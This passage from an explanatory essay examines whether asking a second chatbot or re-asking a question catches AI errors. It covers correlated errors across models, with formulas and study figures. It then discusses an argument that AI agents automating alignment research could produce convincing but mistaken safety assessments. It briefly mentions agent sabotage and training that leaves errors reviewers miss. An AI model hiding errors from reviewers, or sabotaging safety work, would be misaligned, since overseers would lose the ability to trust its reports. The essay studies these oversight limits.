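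Asking a question again in different words has a similar weakness. Even a newer model can repeat the same mistake five times. In the spatial tests by Imran and Lee, the method that relied partly on such repetition performed at chance level, accepting nearly all of one model's answers and rejecting nearly all of the other's.

### Asking a second model

Goldman's paper explains when a second opinion is worth having. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, hearing it again from a follower gives you no further reason to accept it. More generally, if A has made a claim and B agrees, the weight of B's agreement is

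$$\frac{P(\text{B agrees} \mid \text{A's claim is true})}{P(\text{B agrees} \mid \text{A's claim is false})}$$

If B is just as likely to agree with A when A is wrong as when A is right, the ratio is 1 and B's agreement is no evidence that A is right. Suppose chatbot A's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and chatbot B agrees with right answers 95% of the time. B's agreement raises that chance to 97% if B agrees with only 10% of wrong answers, but only to 86% if it agrees with 60% of them.

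Several studies suggest that language models are often closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. In Gorbett and colleagues' own tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

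Choosing a model from another company seems an obvious remedy, but the benefit may be small. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about 6% of them. Using one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, which would raise that share to 13% and 11%. In their actual data, pairing models from different families instead of the same one changed the share from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate second model would usually help more than choosing one less similar to the first.

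Disagreement between the models is still a useful warning. In the example with a correlation of 0.36, the second model would object to about half of the false claims that the first accepted. Both models in these experiments judged the same fixed claims, but Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more closely related when one model reviews another's work, as users would normally ask it to. Goldman's analysis suggests asking the second chatbot the original question without showing it the first answer, or having it check the tax authority's guidance, so that it has some chance of reaching a different conclusion.

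### When experts can't check the work either

Some work is hard even for specialists to judge. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss a plan to have AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Each generation of agents would help establish that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

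Bowkis and colleagues argue that parts of this research have no clear standard of success, and that human judgment of them is systematically flawed. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see how it would behave, so researchers have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much the results prove. But to check whether good performance on a proxy carries over to the real task, they would need to evaluate the real task, which they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how AI generalizes to predict when a proxy will work, or find better ways to evaluate the real task.

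Training may make the problem worse. If companies reward agents for work that reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An agent's record on mistakes people can see would then become a less reliable guide to the ones they can't. More evidence may not help much, because ten reassuring papers can all depend on the same false assumption, just as three bad drawings can all result from the same inability to see.

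In most fields, later results expose such errors. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. The tax office may eventually tell a taxpayer about a mistake in a return. But Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment research, people could deploy a dangerous AI based on a mistaken assessment before anyone found the mistake.

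This is an argument rather than an experiment, and how predictably AI generalizes is still an open question. To study that question, Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that only specialists can judge, with the specialists' verdicts as the known answers. The same design would be needed to test whether how well a chatbot judges its drawings predicts how well it judges its tax advice. Chatbots would assess their own drawings and tax answers, laypeople would judge the drawings, and accountants would grade the tax answers.
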